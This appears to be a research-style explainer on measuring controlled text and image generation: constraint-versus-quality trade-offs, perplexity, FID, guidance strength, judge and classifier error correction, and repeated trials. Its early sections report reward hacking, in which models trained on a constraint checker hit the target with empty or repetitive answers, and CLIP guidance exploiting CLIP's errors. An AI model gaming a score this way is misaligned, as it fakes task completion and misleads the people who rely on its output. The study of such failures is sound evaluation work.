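A model can meet a constraint by writing an answer with almost no content. To see how much quality models lose this way, Yoon and colleagues ran leading models on IFBench and compared each model's answers to the same requests with and without a constraint. A program checked whether the answers met the constraint. Three judge models (GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) rated from 1 to 10 how well each answer dealt with the request, and the researchers averaged their ratings.

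In one case, the constraint was to include exactly five numbers. Without this constraint, DeepSeek V4 Pro wrote a proper explanation, which the judges rated 9.33. With it, the model wrote only "No. 0 1 2 3 4," and the rating fell to 2.00. This answer still gets full marks on IFBench because it contains five numbers.

Yoon and colleagues picked that case because it is striking, but the general pattern is similar. The models they compared all did well on the requests alone. Quality fell when the constraint was added, most of all for the models with the highest constraint scores. Those models differ in many other ways, though, so the comparison can't show that optimizing for constraint scores caused the loss.

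### When the constraint score becomes the goal

Training gives better evidence, because it allows a comparison of the same model before and after. In reinforcement learning, a model tries many answers, and training makes the kinds that earn a reward more likely. Yoon and colleagues used the constraint checker as the reward for three small models, two of them with reasoning switched both on and off. These are the averages over the five settings:

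| | Constraint satisfaction | Response quality (1–10) |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 26.98% | 4.51 |
| Trained on the constraint score | 44.93% | 2.96 |
| Trained with a likelihood-based correction | 34.64% | 4.59 |

The second row is an example of *reward hacking*, in which a model learns to raise its score without doing the job the score is meant to measure. One request was for definitions of preludes, caprichos, romances and ballads, with "!?!?" in place of bullet points. After training, a model put "!?!?" in front of each of the four words and defined none of them. Its answer met the formatting constraint but got 1 out of 10 for quality. Only GPT-5.6 Sol rated these answers, but almost any judge would rate this one poorly.

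The third row shows what the constraint score leaves out. Write $x$ for the request, $c$ for the constraint and $y$ for the answer. By Bayes' rule, the probability of an answer given both the request and the constraint is

$$p(y \mid x, c) \;\propto\; p(c \mid x, y)\; p(y \mid x)$$

The first factor is whether the answer meets the constraint, which the program checks. The second is how likely the answer would be without the constraint. Four words without definitions are a very unlikely reply to a request for definitions, but the program does not measure this. The correction adds a small bonus for compliant answers whose likelihood is in a normal range, and gives no reward to answers that are suspiciously likely.

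### Fluency, diversity and realism

Judge models are slow and costly, so many studies measure quality with formulas instead. The usual measure of fluency is *perplexity*, which comes from the same kind of likelihood. For a text of $T$ tokens (the small pieces in which a model reads and writes),

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(w_t \mid w_1, \dots, w_{t-1})\right)$$

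A perplexity of 4 means that the scoring model's average uncertainty about the next token equals that of a choice among four equally likely tokens. Lower values are supposed to mean more fluent text.

But repetition is also easy to predict. Yoon and colleagues rewarded one small model directly for likelihood, on top of the constraint score. Its average log-likelihood per token rose from −1.50 to −0.68, which lowered perplexity, the measure of fluency, from about 4.5 to 2.0. Meanwhile, its answers grew from 485 to 1,677 tokens through repetition, and their quality fell from 3.98 to 1.91.

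Perplexity also goes up whenever a text contains rare words, so a discharge letter looks less fluent for naming warfarin. *SLOR*, the syntactic log-odds ratio, corrects for this by subtracting the log-probability that the words would have from their individual frequencies alone:

$$\text{SLOR}(s) = \frac{\log p(s) - \log p_u(s)}{|s|}$$

Here $p(s)$ is the model's probability for the sentence, $p_u(s)$ is the product of the frequencies of its words, and $|s|$ is its length. A higher score is better. Neither measure detects factual errors. For example, "Take one 50 mg tablet" is about as fluent as "Take one 5 mg tablet", although the dose is ten times as large.

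*Distinct-n* can catch the repetition that perplexity misses. It is the number of different runs of $n$ words divided by the total number of runs:

$$\text{Distinct-}n = \frac{\text{different runs of } n \text{ words}}{\text{all runs of } n \text{ words}}$$

Distinct-2 is the number of different pairs of neighbouring words divided by the total number of pairs. "Take one tablet take one tablet take one tablet" has eight pairs but only three different ones, so its Distinct-2 is 3/8, or about 0.38. Computed on tokens, the small model's Distinct-2 was 0.713 before training and 0.177 after the likelihood reward. Some of that drop comes from length, since any long text reuses common pairs such as "of the". A high value doesn't mean that the text is good, because words drawn at random from a dictionary would score close to 1.

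Distinct-n can also measure variety across a whole batch of outputs, where the desired value depends on the task. It should be high when a teacher asks for thirty different exercises, but not when a hospital sends the same warning to every patient on warfarin.

For images, the usual measure of realism is the *Fréchet Inception Distance* (FID). An image classifier called Inception turns each picture into 2,048 numbers. The FID compares the average and the spread of those numbers in a set of real pictures ($r$) and a set of generated ones ($g$):

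$$\text{FID} = \lVert \mu_r - \mu_g \rVert^2 + \operatorname{Tr}\!\left(\Sigma_r + \Sigma_g - 2(\Sigma_r \Sigma_g)^{1/2}\right)$$

The $\mu$ terms are averages, and the $\Sigma$ terms are covariance matrices, which describe how much the numbers vary and how they vary together. $\operatorname{Tr}$ is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Lower scores are better.

You can't use the FID to judge a single picture because one picture has no spread. Suppose each picture had only one number instead of 2,048. The formula would then reduce to $(\mu_r - \mu_g)^2 + (\sigma_r - \sigma_g)^2$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation. If the real photographs average 5 with a standard deviation of 2, one flawless picture with the value 5 gets $0^2 + 2^2 = 4$. A set that averages 6 with the same standard deviation as the photographs gets $1^2 + 0^2 = 1$, which is better. Because the FID compares only the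 mean and spread of whole sets, a good score over thousands of pictures doesn't rule out a few with six-fingered hands.

The FID is also calculated without the prompts, so matching every picture to the wrong prompt would not change the score. Zero isn't a realistic target. In tests by Xia and colleagues, 10,000 real photographs scored 4.44 and one generator scored 4.47. Inception was trained on everyday photographs, so studies of synthetic X-rays sometimes replace it with a network trained on medical images.

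### Guidance strength in image models

Many image generators have a setting that trades obedience against realism fairly directly. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, introduced the standard version. At each step, the model estimates the noise in the unfinished picture $z$ twice, once with the prompt $c$ and once without it. It then exaggerates the difference:

$$\tilde\epsilon = \epsilon(z, c) + w\,\big[\epsilon(z, c) - \epsilon(z)\big]$$

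The number $w$ is the *guidance strength*. At 0 the model simply uses the prompt. Higher values push the picture further towards whatever the prompt changes. (Many later papers and products add 1 to this number, so that no guidance is 1.)

Ho and Salimans tested strengths from 0 to 4 on a model that draws a requested class of object, with 50,000 pictures for each value. Besides the FID they reported the *Inception Score*, which is higher when the classifier is sure what each picture shows and the whole set covers many kinds of thing. It doesn't check that the object is the requested one, so it is only a rough stand-in for obedience. Here are four of the strengths:

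| Guidance strength | FID (lower is better) | Inception Score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.27 | 82 |
| 0.3 | 2.43 | 158 |
| 1 | 7.86 | 298 |
| 4 | 21.53 | 421 |

A little guidance improves both scores. With more, the objects become easier to recognise, but the set looks less and less like real photographs. Ho and Salimans saw less variety and oversaturated colours in strongly guided pictures. They also warned that losing variety may be harmful where some groups are already rare in the data.

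The same check works for guide images. When Xia and colleagues raised the guidance for an edge map from 1.0 to 1.5 in one model, the edge F1 score rose from 38.5 to 44.8, but the FID worsened from 4.62 to 5.75. In another model with depth maps, though, the same increase improved the match to the map and barely changed the FID (from 5.66 to 5.59).

Metzer, Elad and colleagues (2026), in *Perception–Alignment Tradeoff in CFG Based Sampling*, proved a limit on how much alignment with a prompt guidance can gain for a given amount of drift from the model's unguided output. They measure alignment by how strongly the model's own probabilities link a picture to the prompt, and drift by how far the guided pictures as a group move away from those the model would produce for that prompt without guidance. On the best possible trade-off curve, a small gain in alignment at guidance strength $w$ adds $w$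 times as much drift. Each further equal gain therefore adds more drift than the last, and no method of sampling from the model can do better than this curve.

That result is consistent with the first two rows of the table, where guidance improved the FID, because the proof compares pictures with the model's unguided output, while the FID compares them with real photographs. If the unguided pictures are poor, moving away from them can be an improvement. Metzer and colleagues summarise their result as stronger alignment "always costs naturalness", which is true only if natural means "like this model's unguided output". The proof also assumes a model that estimates noise perfectly. A system that is still short of the limit can improve both alignment and naturalness, as Xia and colleagues showed with one generator just by discarding its least likely choices at each step.

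The loss of variety differs a lot between prompts. Metzer and colleagues ran FLUX.2, a recent model, at a guidance strength of 6.25, a recommended setting on a scale where 1 means no guidance. Its images of corgis in space all showed the same pose on a bicycle in front of a galaxy. Its images of houses still differed in design and framing even at a strength of 13. An operator who picks one strength for every prompt will therefore lose much more variety on some than on others.

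Guidance can also inflate the automatic score for how well a picture matches its caption. *CLIP guidance*, an older method, steers each picture towards a higher match according to CLIP, the same kind of model that computes CLIPScore. In *GLIDE* (2021), it raised the CLIP score much more than classifier-free guidance did, but people preferred the pictures made with classifier-free guidance, both for realism (82.7 against −73.2 on a chess-style Elo scale) and for matching the caption (110.9 against 29.3). On the usual Elo scale, the realism gap means winning about 71% of comparisons. The paper explains that CLIP guidance finds pictures that exploit CLIP's errors, an image version of the "!?!?" list.

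### Reporting obedience and quality together

The simplest report gives separate scores for control and quality. Readers can see what went wrong, but not which of two systems to choose when one follows controls better and the other writes better. Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Don't Lose Focus*, faced this problem with methods that steer a language model by adjusting its internal activations. They reported four steering scores and four scores on unrelated tasks, then ranked the methods on each and averaged the ranks.

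Average ranks can hide large differences between methods because they show the order but not the size of the gaps. Two of the methods had nearly equal average ranks, 4.63 and 4.75, but the model solved 10.2% of a set of school maths problems with the first and 60.5% with the second, compared with 75.2% without steering. Luo and colleagues also chose each method's strength to get the best steering score and only then measured the damage, so a weaker setting might have made some of the methods look much better.

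A *trade-off curve* avoids that problem by plotting obedience against quality at many control strengths. *Information-Theoretic Classifier-Free Guidance with Adaptive Schedule Optimization* (2026) does this with CLIP score and FID, and counts a method as better if it has a higher CLIP score at a similar FID, or a lower FID at a similar CLIP score. It doesn't compare methods at the same setting, because the same number can mean different things in different methods. Lyu and colleagues instead compared models only at the same guidance strength, which is fair if they all use it in the same way.

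If two curves cross, neither system is better overall, and the choice depends on how closely the user needs the output to follow the controls. A curve is also only as reliable as its two measures. *Greedy Growing Enables High-Resolution Pixel-Based Diffusion Models* (2024) notes that researchers commonly use such curves to choose guidance strengths but treat the scores as loose guides, and that pushing the CLIP score too far gives saturated, cartoonish pictures. *Geometry-Aware Diffusion Guidance via Curvature-Adaptive Tubular Correction* (2026) sensibly reports saturation and contrast as well, but it uses only 1,000 captions, and 1,000 pictures are too few to estimate the spread of 2,048 numbers reliably.

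An operator deciding whether to release a product may prefer a *joint pass rate*, the share of outputs that both satisfy the constraint and reach a minimum quality. As with prompts that contain several constraints, the researcher has to check each output against both criteria, because the joint rate can't be calculated from the two separate rates.

A joint pass rate counts an output only if it follows the controls and meets a quality threshold. The all-or-nothing pass rate on AdvancedIF works in roughly this way, since its rubrics cover the request as well as the constraints. Training on the constraint score raised one small model's IFBench score from 22.2% to 41.4%, but its AdvancedIF pass rate fell from 18.1% to 12.4%. The pass rate fell in three of the five settings that Yoon and colleagues tested and rose in the other two. The weakness of a joint pass rate is that someone has to choose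 the quality threshold, and an answer just below it counts the same as a useless one.

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, used a single combined score instead. Their benchmark compares ways of making a model work a concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, into its answers. A judge model gives each answer 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept, for relevance to the instruction and for fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean, which Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, write out as

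$$\text{overall} = \frac{3}{\dfrac{1}{\text{concept}} + \dfrac{1}{\text{instruction}} + \dfrac{1}{\text{fluency}}}$$

If any score is 0, the overall score is 0. Take an answer that mentions the bridge constantly in perfect English but ignores the question. It gets 2 for the concept, 2 for fluency and 0 for the instruction. Here it is next to two other answers:

| Three scores | Arithmetic mean | Harmonic mean |
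|---|---|---|
| 2, 2, 0 | 1.33 | 0 |
| 2, 1, 1 | 1.33 | 1.20 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The arithmetic mean gives the useless answer the same score as the second answer and a higher score than the third. The harmonic mean ranks it last. The difference mattered in Wu and colleagues' tests because every steering method made answers less relevant to the instruction as its strength increased. With an arithmetic mean, a higher concept score could have offset much of that loss.

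AxBench computes the harmonic mean of the three scores for each answer and then averages over the answers. This order also matters. Suppose one answer scores 2, 2, 0 and another scores 2, 0, 2. Both have a harmonic mean of 0, so the average is 0. Averaging each of the three scores across the answers first gives 2, 1, 1, which has a harmonic mean of 1.20, even though neither answer is usable.

A harmonic mean also depends on where each scale starts. Quality here was rated from 1 to 10. If we divide the ratings by 10, the harmonic mean of average constraint satisfaction and average quality rises from 0.34 to 0.36 after training on the constraint score, so training seems to have helped. If we instead rescale the ratings so that 1 becomes 0 and 10 becomes 1, the harmonic mean falls from 0.32 to 0.29, and training seems to have done harm. AxBench avoids this problem because its scales start at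 0, but its single number still doesn't show which of the three scores was low. Prompting, the best method in the benchmark, averaged 0.894 out of 2, which could mean that about 45% of the answers were perfect and the rest scored 0, or that nearly all were mediocre.

For a hospital, the joint pass rate is probably the best main figure to report, with the separate scores beside it to show what needs fixing. Trade-off curves are more useful earlier, when someone is still choosing the settings.

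### When lower quality is a fair price

Some loss of quality results from doing what the user asked. Yoon and colleagues told their judges to consider depth, including whether an answer covers its topic thoroughly and in enough detail. A 150-word answer will usually score lower on depth than a 600-word one, however well the model uses its 150 words. If a hospital sets the limit because patients don't read long letters, the missing detail is not a fault.

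The fair comparison is with the best answer that keeps to the same limit. Suppose a model's unrestricted letter would get 9 out of 10, the best possible letter under 150 words would get 8, and the model's own short letter gets 5. The constraint accounts for one point of the loss and the model for the other three. Nobody knows exactly what the best possible short letter would score, but testers can estimate it by having an expert write one, or by having the model write fifty and a judge pick the best one that complies. The judge should also know the limit and why it exists.

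Yoon and colleagues' training results allow a similar check. In some cases, a model met the constraint both before and after training, so meeting it can't explain any change in quality. Quality still fell by 1.26 points in those cases. One request was to explain a piece of code without using any word more than five times. Before training, the model did so in a few clear sentences and scored 7 out of 10, but after training on the constraint score, it replied with only the word "config".

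Where the model failed the constraint before training and passed it afterwards, quality fell by 2.05 points. Some of that drop may have been necessary to meet the constraint, but probably not much, because quality fell by only 0.28 points in such cases with the likelihood-based correction, although the two groups contain different prompts.

A hospital still can't tell from an average rating whether the right things were cut. A generator could get the longer warfarin letter under 150 words by removing either the advice on walking and support stockings or the warning about bleeding. A judge that scores general depth might take off the same number of points for either cut. A short rubric listing what the letter must contain would distinguish between them, and a doctor could write one for warfarin in a few minutes.

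## Errors in the classifiers and models that do the scoring

Classifiers, detectors and judge models all make mistakes, and the mistakes rarely cancel out. The share of outputs that a checker passes can therefore be well above or below the share that satisfies the control, and checking more outputs doesn't remove the difference.

### How scoring errors bias a success rate

Suppose a hospital uses a classifier to check 1,000 discharge letters for a warning about bleeding, and 850 of them contain one. The classifier passes 90% of the letters with a warning (its *true-positive rate*) and 10% of the letters without one (its *false-positive rate*):

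| | Letters | Letters the classifier passes |
|---|---|---|
| With a warning | 850 | 765 |
| Without a warning | 150 | 15 |
| Total | 1,000 | 780 |

The hospital would report 78%, which is seven points too low. If $p$ is the true success rate, $t$ the true-positive rate and $f$ the false-positive rate, the observed rate is

$$q = t\,p + f\,(1-p)$$

Anyone who knows $t$ and $f$ can work backwards from the observed rate to the true one:

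$$p = \frac{q-f}{t-f} = \frac{0.78-0.10}{0.90-0.10} = 0.85$$

The same classifier gives a weak generator too high a score. If only 30% of the generator's letters had a warning, the classifier would pass 34%. A true gap of 55 points between the two generators would be measured as 44 points.

A highly accurate classifier can still fail to tell correct outputs from incorrect ones. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) points out that a judge that accepts most answers looks accurate whenever most answers are correct. A classifier that passed every letter would judge 85% of these letters correctly, but $t$ and $f$ would both be 1 and the formula would divide zero by zero.

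### One classifier, different error rates

Counting a classifier's verdicts and reporting the total, a method called *classify and count*, is standard practice in research on controlled generation. *Do NOT Classify and Count* (Saaro, von Däniken et al., 2026) tested the method on 60,000 outputs. Three language models each wrote 10,000 very short stories with a positive, neutral or negative tone, and three image models each drew 10,000 pictures of one to six animals. Classifiers scored all the outputs, and two researchers also labelled 100 from each generator, 600 in all.

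The researchers judged that 87% of the stories by Llama 3.3 70B had the right tone. A small sentiment classifier put the figure at 61%, Llama 3.2 3B at 72% and GPT-5 at 80%. All three were too strict. Of the 87 stories that the researchers accepted, the classifier wrongly failed 27, Llama 3.2 3B failed 15 and GPT-5 failed 12. None of the three passed any of the 13 stories that the researchers rejected.

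It would be convenient to measure a classifier's error rates once and reuse them, but they depend on what it is looking at. These are the results for LLaVA, a vision-language model that counted the animals:

| Image generator | Correct pictures passed | Incorrect pictures passed |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 48 of 61 (79%) | 9 of 39 (23%) |
| FLUX.1-dev | 58 of 65 (89%) | 4 of 35 (11%) |
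| Stable Cascade | 0 of 5 | 0 of 95 |

Some of these differences could be due to chance, since the numbers are small. But generators differ in style and in the mistakes they make, so a classifier may score some generators more accurately than others. GenEval's detector came to agree less with human judgement for much the same reason.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that correcting two models' scores with the same judge error rates can make a wrong ranking worse. Two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered biology questions with known answers, and two judge models marked them. Gemma 3 was actually 4.8 percentage points better, but the uncorrected verdicts put it 12.7 points behind with one judge and 11.5 with the other. Correcting both models with a single set of error rates widened those gaps to 33.0 and 21.8 points, and the confidence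 intervals ruled out a tie.

The judges were much worse at telling right answers from wrong ones for Gemma 3 than for Qwen. For one judge, $t - f$ was 0.09 on Gemma 3 and 0.38 on Qwen. The formula divides by that difference, so errors in the rates have a larger effect when the difference is small. Using separate rates for each model removed the confident wrong answer, but with that judge the interval ran from 64 points behind to 53 points ahead. Another method, PPI++, starts from the success rate in the human-labelled sample and uses the machine verdicts only to adjust it. It gave the right winner but put the lead at 13 to 15 points, about three times its true size.

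### Correcting the count with human labels

The plain formula treats the error rates as known. In practice they are estimated from a small sample, so the formula's results are uncertain too. For Llama 3.3 70B, the formula changes the three classifiers' results from 61%, 72% and 80% to 88%, 87% and 92%. The corrected results are much closer together, but the last is still five points above the human figure.

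Saaro and colleagues use a Bayesian method that keeps track of this uncertainty. It describes each unknown rate with a Beta distribution, a curve over the numbers from 0 to 1 that gets narrower as the evidence grows. With GPT-5 as the classifier, it works like this:

1. Have people label 100 of the generator's outputs. They accept 87, so the curve for the true success rate $p$ is Beta(88, 14), which has an average of about 0.86.
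2. Compare the classifier with those labels. GPT-5 passed 75 of the 87 good stories, so the curve for $t$ is Beta(76, 13).
3. Do the same for the 13 bad stories. GPT-5 passed none, so the curve for $f$ is Beta(1, 14). Its average is 0.07 rather than 0, because 13 stories are too few to prove that GPT-5 never passes a bad one.
4. Count the classifier's passes among the other 9,900 outputs. For any values of $p$, $t$ and $f$, the expected share is $tp + f(1-p)$.
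5. Draw many combinations of $p$, $t$ and $f$, favouring those that fit both the curves and the count. The spread of $p$ among them is the corrected estimate.

Calculated from the published variances, the corrected estimates for the three classifiers are between about 86% and 89%. With GPT-5, the standard deviation is 2.2 percentage points, compared with 3.4 for the 100 human labels alone. The raw count has a standard deviation of only 0.4 points, so it looks the most precise of the three, but it is about seven points too low.

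The machine verdicts add surprisingly little. GPT-5's 9,900 verdicts on these stories were worth about 104 extra human labels, and the small classifier's were worth 28. The best result was 270, for the detector DETR on FLUX.1's pictures. More verdicts wouldn't help much, because they reduce the uncertainty in the observed rate $q$ but not in $t$ and $f$. More human labels would help, since in a simulation with 500 of them, GPT-5's verdicts were worth roughly another 480.

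The correction also changes how sure a tester can be about which generator is better. Going by the human labels alone, there is an 85% chance that Llama 3.3 70B controls tone better than Llama 2 7B. The classifiers put that chance at:

| Classifier | Raw count | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Small sentiment classifier | 0% | 74% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 67% | 89% |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 97% |

The image results are harder to trust. Saaro and colleagues report that Stable Diffusion 3.5 is certain to be better than FLUX.1 according to the raw counts from all three detectors, but in their table, two of the three detectors passed more of FLUX.1's pictures.

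A hundred labels per generator is a reasonable minimum, but some purposes need more. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, calculate that a 95% interval less than 10 points wide takes about 200 labels in one typical case, half on good outputs and half on bad ones. Bad outputs are hard to collect from a good generator. At Llama 3.3 70B's failure rate, people would have to read about 770 stories to find 100 failures. The split doesn't have to be even, though, and when most outputs pass, it is better to label more good outputs than bad ones.

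Lee and colleagues also ask whether the classifier is worth using, since the same people could score a sample of outputs themselves. In the hospital's case, with rates of 0.9 and 0.1 and a true success rate of 85%, the human sample is slightly more precise by their formula, even if the classifier checks an unlimited number of letters. None of the seven judges they tried on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers, was good enough to beat human labels alone, but GPT-4.1-mini was good enough on an easier benchmark. The method of Saaro and colleagues does better here because it also counts the human labels as direct evidence about the success rate.

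### Twelve older systems on the same test

Published success rates usually come from one uncorrected classifier, and each research group chooses its own. Lorandi and Belz (2025), in *A Comparative Study of Controlled Text Generation Systems Using Level-Playing-Field Evaluation Principles*, re-ran 12 systems on the same four sets of prompts. They scored sentiment with three classifiers and topic with another three, and averaged the results. They could compare only eight of the new scores with published ones, from six of the systems:

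| Control | System | Published | Re-run | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Prior CTG | 99.7% | 91.6% | −8.1 |
| Sentiment | DisCup | 94.3% | 92.2% | −2.1 |
| Sentiment | BOLT | 80.1% | 64.9% | −15.2 |
| Sentiment | DExperts | 95.4% | 50.5% | −44.9 |
| Sentiment | PPLM | 78.8% | 82.2% | +3.4 |
| Sentiment | CAT-PAW | 52.1% | 65.2% | +13.2 |
| Topic | Prior CTG | 97.8% | 89.7% | −8.1 |
| Topic | CAT-PAW | 49.1% | 76.5% | +27.4 |

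Lorandi and Belz conclude that results mostly got worse, and five of the eight did. On average, sentiment scores fell by 9 points, but by less than 2 without DExperts, and the two topic scores rose by nearly 10. Keywords, and sentiment and topic together, had no published scores to compare. The stronger finding is that the old and new scores barely correlate (0.31, not statistically significant), so the published scores are a poor guide to which system is better.

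DExperts' score is what chance would give on a choice between positive and negative. All three classifiers agreed on it to within half a point, so a faulty classifier is an unlikely explanation. The control may not have taken effect in the re-run. *Reproducing the Metric-Based Evaluation of a Set of Controllable Text Generation Techniques* (2024), by the same two researchers, found that repeating an automatic evaluation didn't always give the original results and sometimes exposed errors in the original work.

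Using three classifiers shows how much the scores depend on the choice of classifier. GeDi, another of the systems, scored 95%, 98% and 81% for sentiment. It scored higher than Prior CTG with two of the classifiers and lower with the third. But averaging biased scores doesn't remove the bias, as the results for Llama 3.3 70B show. The three classifiers' average is 71%, while people found 87%. Lorandi and Belz had no human labels, so they can't tell how far their scores are from the truth.

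The systems are also old. Lorandi and Belz searched the literature in September 2023. Most of the systems steer GPT-2, a model from 2019, and the newest models are Llama 2 and Falcon. Lorandi and Belz found that specialised methods control text better than general-purpose models, but this is weak evidence about current models.

### How well judge models agree with experts

Judge models have the same problem as classifiers, and studies often hide it by reporting raw agreement. Suppose 90% of a generator's outputs are good, and a judge passes 90% of them and agrees with experts 85% of the time. Two raters who each passed 90% at random would already agree 82% of the time. *Cohen's kappa* measures how much of the remaining room the judge fills:

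$$\kappa = \frac{\text{agreement} - \text{chance agreement}}{1 - \text{chance agreement}} = \frac{0.85-0.82}{1-0.82} \approx 0.17$$

This judge would pass three-quarters of the bad outputs.

In *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review of medical uses, raw agreement between LLM judges and experts ranged from 66% to 96% across 13 studies, with a median of 83%. Narrow questions tend to give the best results. *Are LLMs Ready to Assist Physicians?* (2026) reports that GPT-5.4-mini agreed with trained annotators on 95.4% of 3,864 rubric items, though all the answers came from a single generator. *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams* (2026) reports that DeepSeek V4 Pro reached a kappa of 0.65 with medical experts on open exam questions. Some of the disagreements were about language, such as poor Polish or wrong terminology.

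A judge can also score well overall and still be useless on some criteria. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a comparison of five judges with clinicians in which even the best judge matched the clinicians on only some of the eleven criteria. It recommends checking a judge against physicians separately for each criterion, which seems right for any rubric that covers criteria as different as tone and drug safety.

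### Order, length, wording and model family

*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 language-model judges on three benchmarks, collecting about 541,000 verdicts. A judge comparing two answers may favour one because of its position. When each pair is shown in both orders, an unbiased judge would pick each position half the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro deviated from an even split by 0.2 percentage points, GPT-5.4 by 8.3 and Qwen 3 8B, the worst, by 19.2. Repeating the test doesn't reveal this bias. Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash had test–retest reliability above 0.95 despite strong position bias, because they consistently made the same mistake.

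A judge's performance on one benchmark also only weakly predicts its performance on another. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth of the 21 judges on a benchmark of human preferences and twentieth on one with objectively correct answers.

Evidence is mixed on whether an answer's length affects verdicts. Norman and colleagues found almost no relationship, with correlations below 0.011. *Judging the Judges* (2026) padded answers with filler, which is a better test because extra length in ordinary answers often comes with extra content. It found that most of its five judges preferred longer answers, while Claude Sonnet 4 preferred shorter ones. For judges that look at both images and text, *MM-JudgeBias* (2026) found that length had a stronger effect than order.

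*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) reports that telling a judge who wrote an answer can bias its verdict in either direction, so it is safer to leave the generator's name out of the judge's prompt.

Judges may also favour models from their own company. Afrasyab (2026), in *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, deleted the second half of the user's last message in 50 health conversations and had four models reply. Four judges, one from each model's company, then decided whether each reply allowed for the missing information. After adjusting for each judge's overall leniency, Afrasyab found that judges rated their own company's model more favourably. For GPT-5.5 the advantage was about 10 percentage points, enough to change which model looked safest.

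The p-value of 0.04 (1 in 24) is the lowest the test could give, because it compared the real pairing of judges and models with all 24 possible pairings. With only four judges, the result is suggestive but not conclusive. A judge might also score its own company's model higher because that model's answers are better. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) describes studies that separate this explanation from bias by using tasks with checkable answers.

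### What the remedies cost

| Remedy | What it reduces | Cost or limit |
|---|---|---|
| Show each pair in both orders | Order bias | Twice as many judge calls |
| Use judges from several companies | One judge's quirks and family preference | More calls, and shared errors remain |
| Ask narrower questions | Disagreement over vague standards | Expert time, and the score may miss what matters |
| Label a calibration sample | Bias in the success rate | About 100 human labels for each generator |

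Adding more judges is the easiest remedy, but it may not help much. In the comparison that *AI Consilium* describes, combining judges into a jury only slightly improved agreement with clinicians. In Afrasyab's study, all four judges were more lenient than the stricter of two independent clinicians, so a majority vote among them would also have been too lenient.

Asking narrower questions can make raters agree much more, at least when they judge images. In *Skill-Aligned Annotation for Reliable Evaluation in Text-to-Image Generation*, Eldesokey, Ramazanova and colleagues (2026) had six people rate images in different ways and measured their agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is like kappa but allows more than two raters. Alpha was 0.63 when people judged whether the writing in an image was correct as a whole, and 0.89 when they marked each word separately. For visual flaws such as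 deformed hands, alpha rose from 0.39 with a five-point scale to 0.82 when people painted over the flawed areas. Agreement stabilized with four or five raters.

Higher agreement doesn't always mean a better measure. The score depends on how much of the picture the painted areas cover, so a sixth finger barely lowers it. All four generators in the final comparison scored above 0.99.

Calibration is the only remedy in the table that estimates how wrong the final number is. It has to be repeated when the generator changes, but if only the judge changes, the hospital can run the new judge on the letters people have already labelled. Fiedler recommends publishing the judge's error rates, with confidence intervals, beside any corrected score.

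### When human raters disagree

All these corrections treat human labels as the truth, but people sometimes disagree about the right label. In Saaro and colleagues' study, the two researchers initially disagreed on 43 of 300 stories and 23 of 300 pictures. They settled each case by discussion, and the correction then treated the agreed label as certain, so its uncertainty range is somewhat too narrow.

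Experts can differ by much more. One of Afrasyab's two clinicians accepted 52% of the 50 replies they both reviewed, and the other accepted 70%. The judges accepted between 66% and 84%, so all of them were more lenient than the first clinician, but at least one was stricter than the second. In a starker case from the medical review, a judge agreed with at least one expert 83% of the time but with the majority only 51% of the time.

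How to handle disagreement between people depends on its cause. Sometimes they lack information. When Eldesokey and colleagues asked whether pictures showed a particular landmark, artistic style or named character, people answered "unsure" 63% of the time, but only 2.5% of the time when they were given three reference photographs. The task itself can also be the problem. After Afrasyab's automatic cuts, 14 of 33 prompts were still answerable, so it wasn't clear that a good reply to those needed to express any doubt.

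If informed people still disagree about a clear question, they probably have different standards, and more labels won't settle the disagreement. One clinician may accept "call us if you notice bleeding" as a warning for a patient on warfarin, while another insists that the warning mention black stools and head injuries. The hospital has to decide which standard to use and write it into the rubric. Until it does, it can run the correction once with each clinician's labels and report both success rates. A majority vote would give a single number, but it would hide that one of the clinicians considers many of the letters unsafe.

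## Repeated trials, reworded requests and rare failures

A success rate from one run per request is weak evidence of how a model will behave once people use it thousands of times. A hospital that wants a model to write its discharge letters has four things to find out:

- Does the same request succeed every time?
- Does it still succeed when a nurse words it differently?
- Does the model keep to its instructions through a long conversation?
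- How much harm do the failures do?

A good result on one of these doesn't guarantee a good result on the others, so each needs its own test.

### The same request, several times

Suppose a model succeeds at a task with probability $p$, and a tester runs the task $k$ times independently. *pass@k* is the probability that at least one attempt succeeds, and *pass^k* is the probability that they all do:

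$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k \qquad\qquad \text{pass}^k = p^k$$

A designer who generates eight posters and keeps the best needs a high pass@8. A hospital sends out whatever the model writes, so pass^8 is closer to what it needs. (τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark, introduced pass^k in 2024.)

With several tasks, the tester works out pass^k for each task and then averages. Here are three invented models that all succeed 90% of the time:

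| Success rate on each task | pass@8 | pass^8 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% on every task | almost 100% | 43% |
| 100% on half the tasks, 80% on the other half | almost 100% | 58% |
| 100% on nine tasks in ten, 0% on the tenth | 90% | 90% |

Pass^8 is the chance that a model completes a task in all eight of eight trials, and it can differ between models with the same average success rate. Suppose three models each average 90%. The first has a 90% chance of success on every task, so its pass^8 is $0.9^8$, or about 43%. The second always succeeds on half the tasks and succeeds 80% of the time on the rest, so its pass^8 is $(1 + 0.8^8)/2$, or about 58%. The third always succeeds on 90% of the tasks and always fails on the others, so its pass^8 is 90%. With a 90% average, pass^8 can be anywhere from 43% to 90%, so a tester has to run each task several times to find it. The third model might be the easiest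 for a hospital to manage, because it always fails on the same tasks and the hospital could give those to a person.

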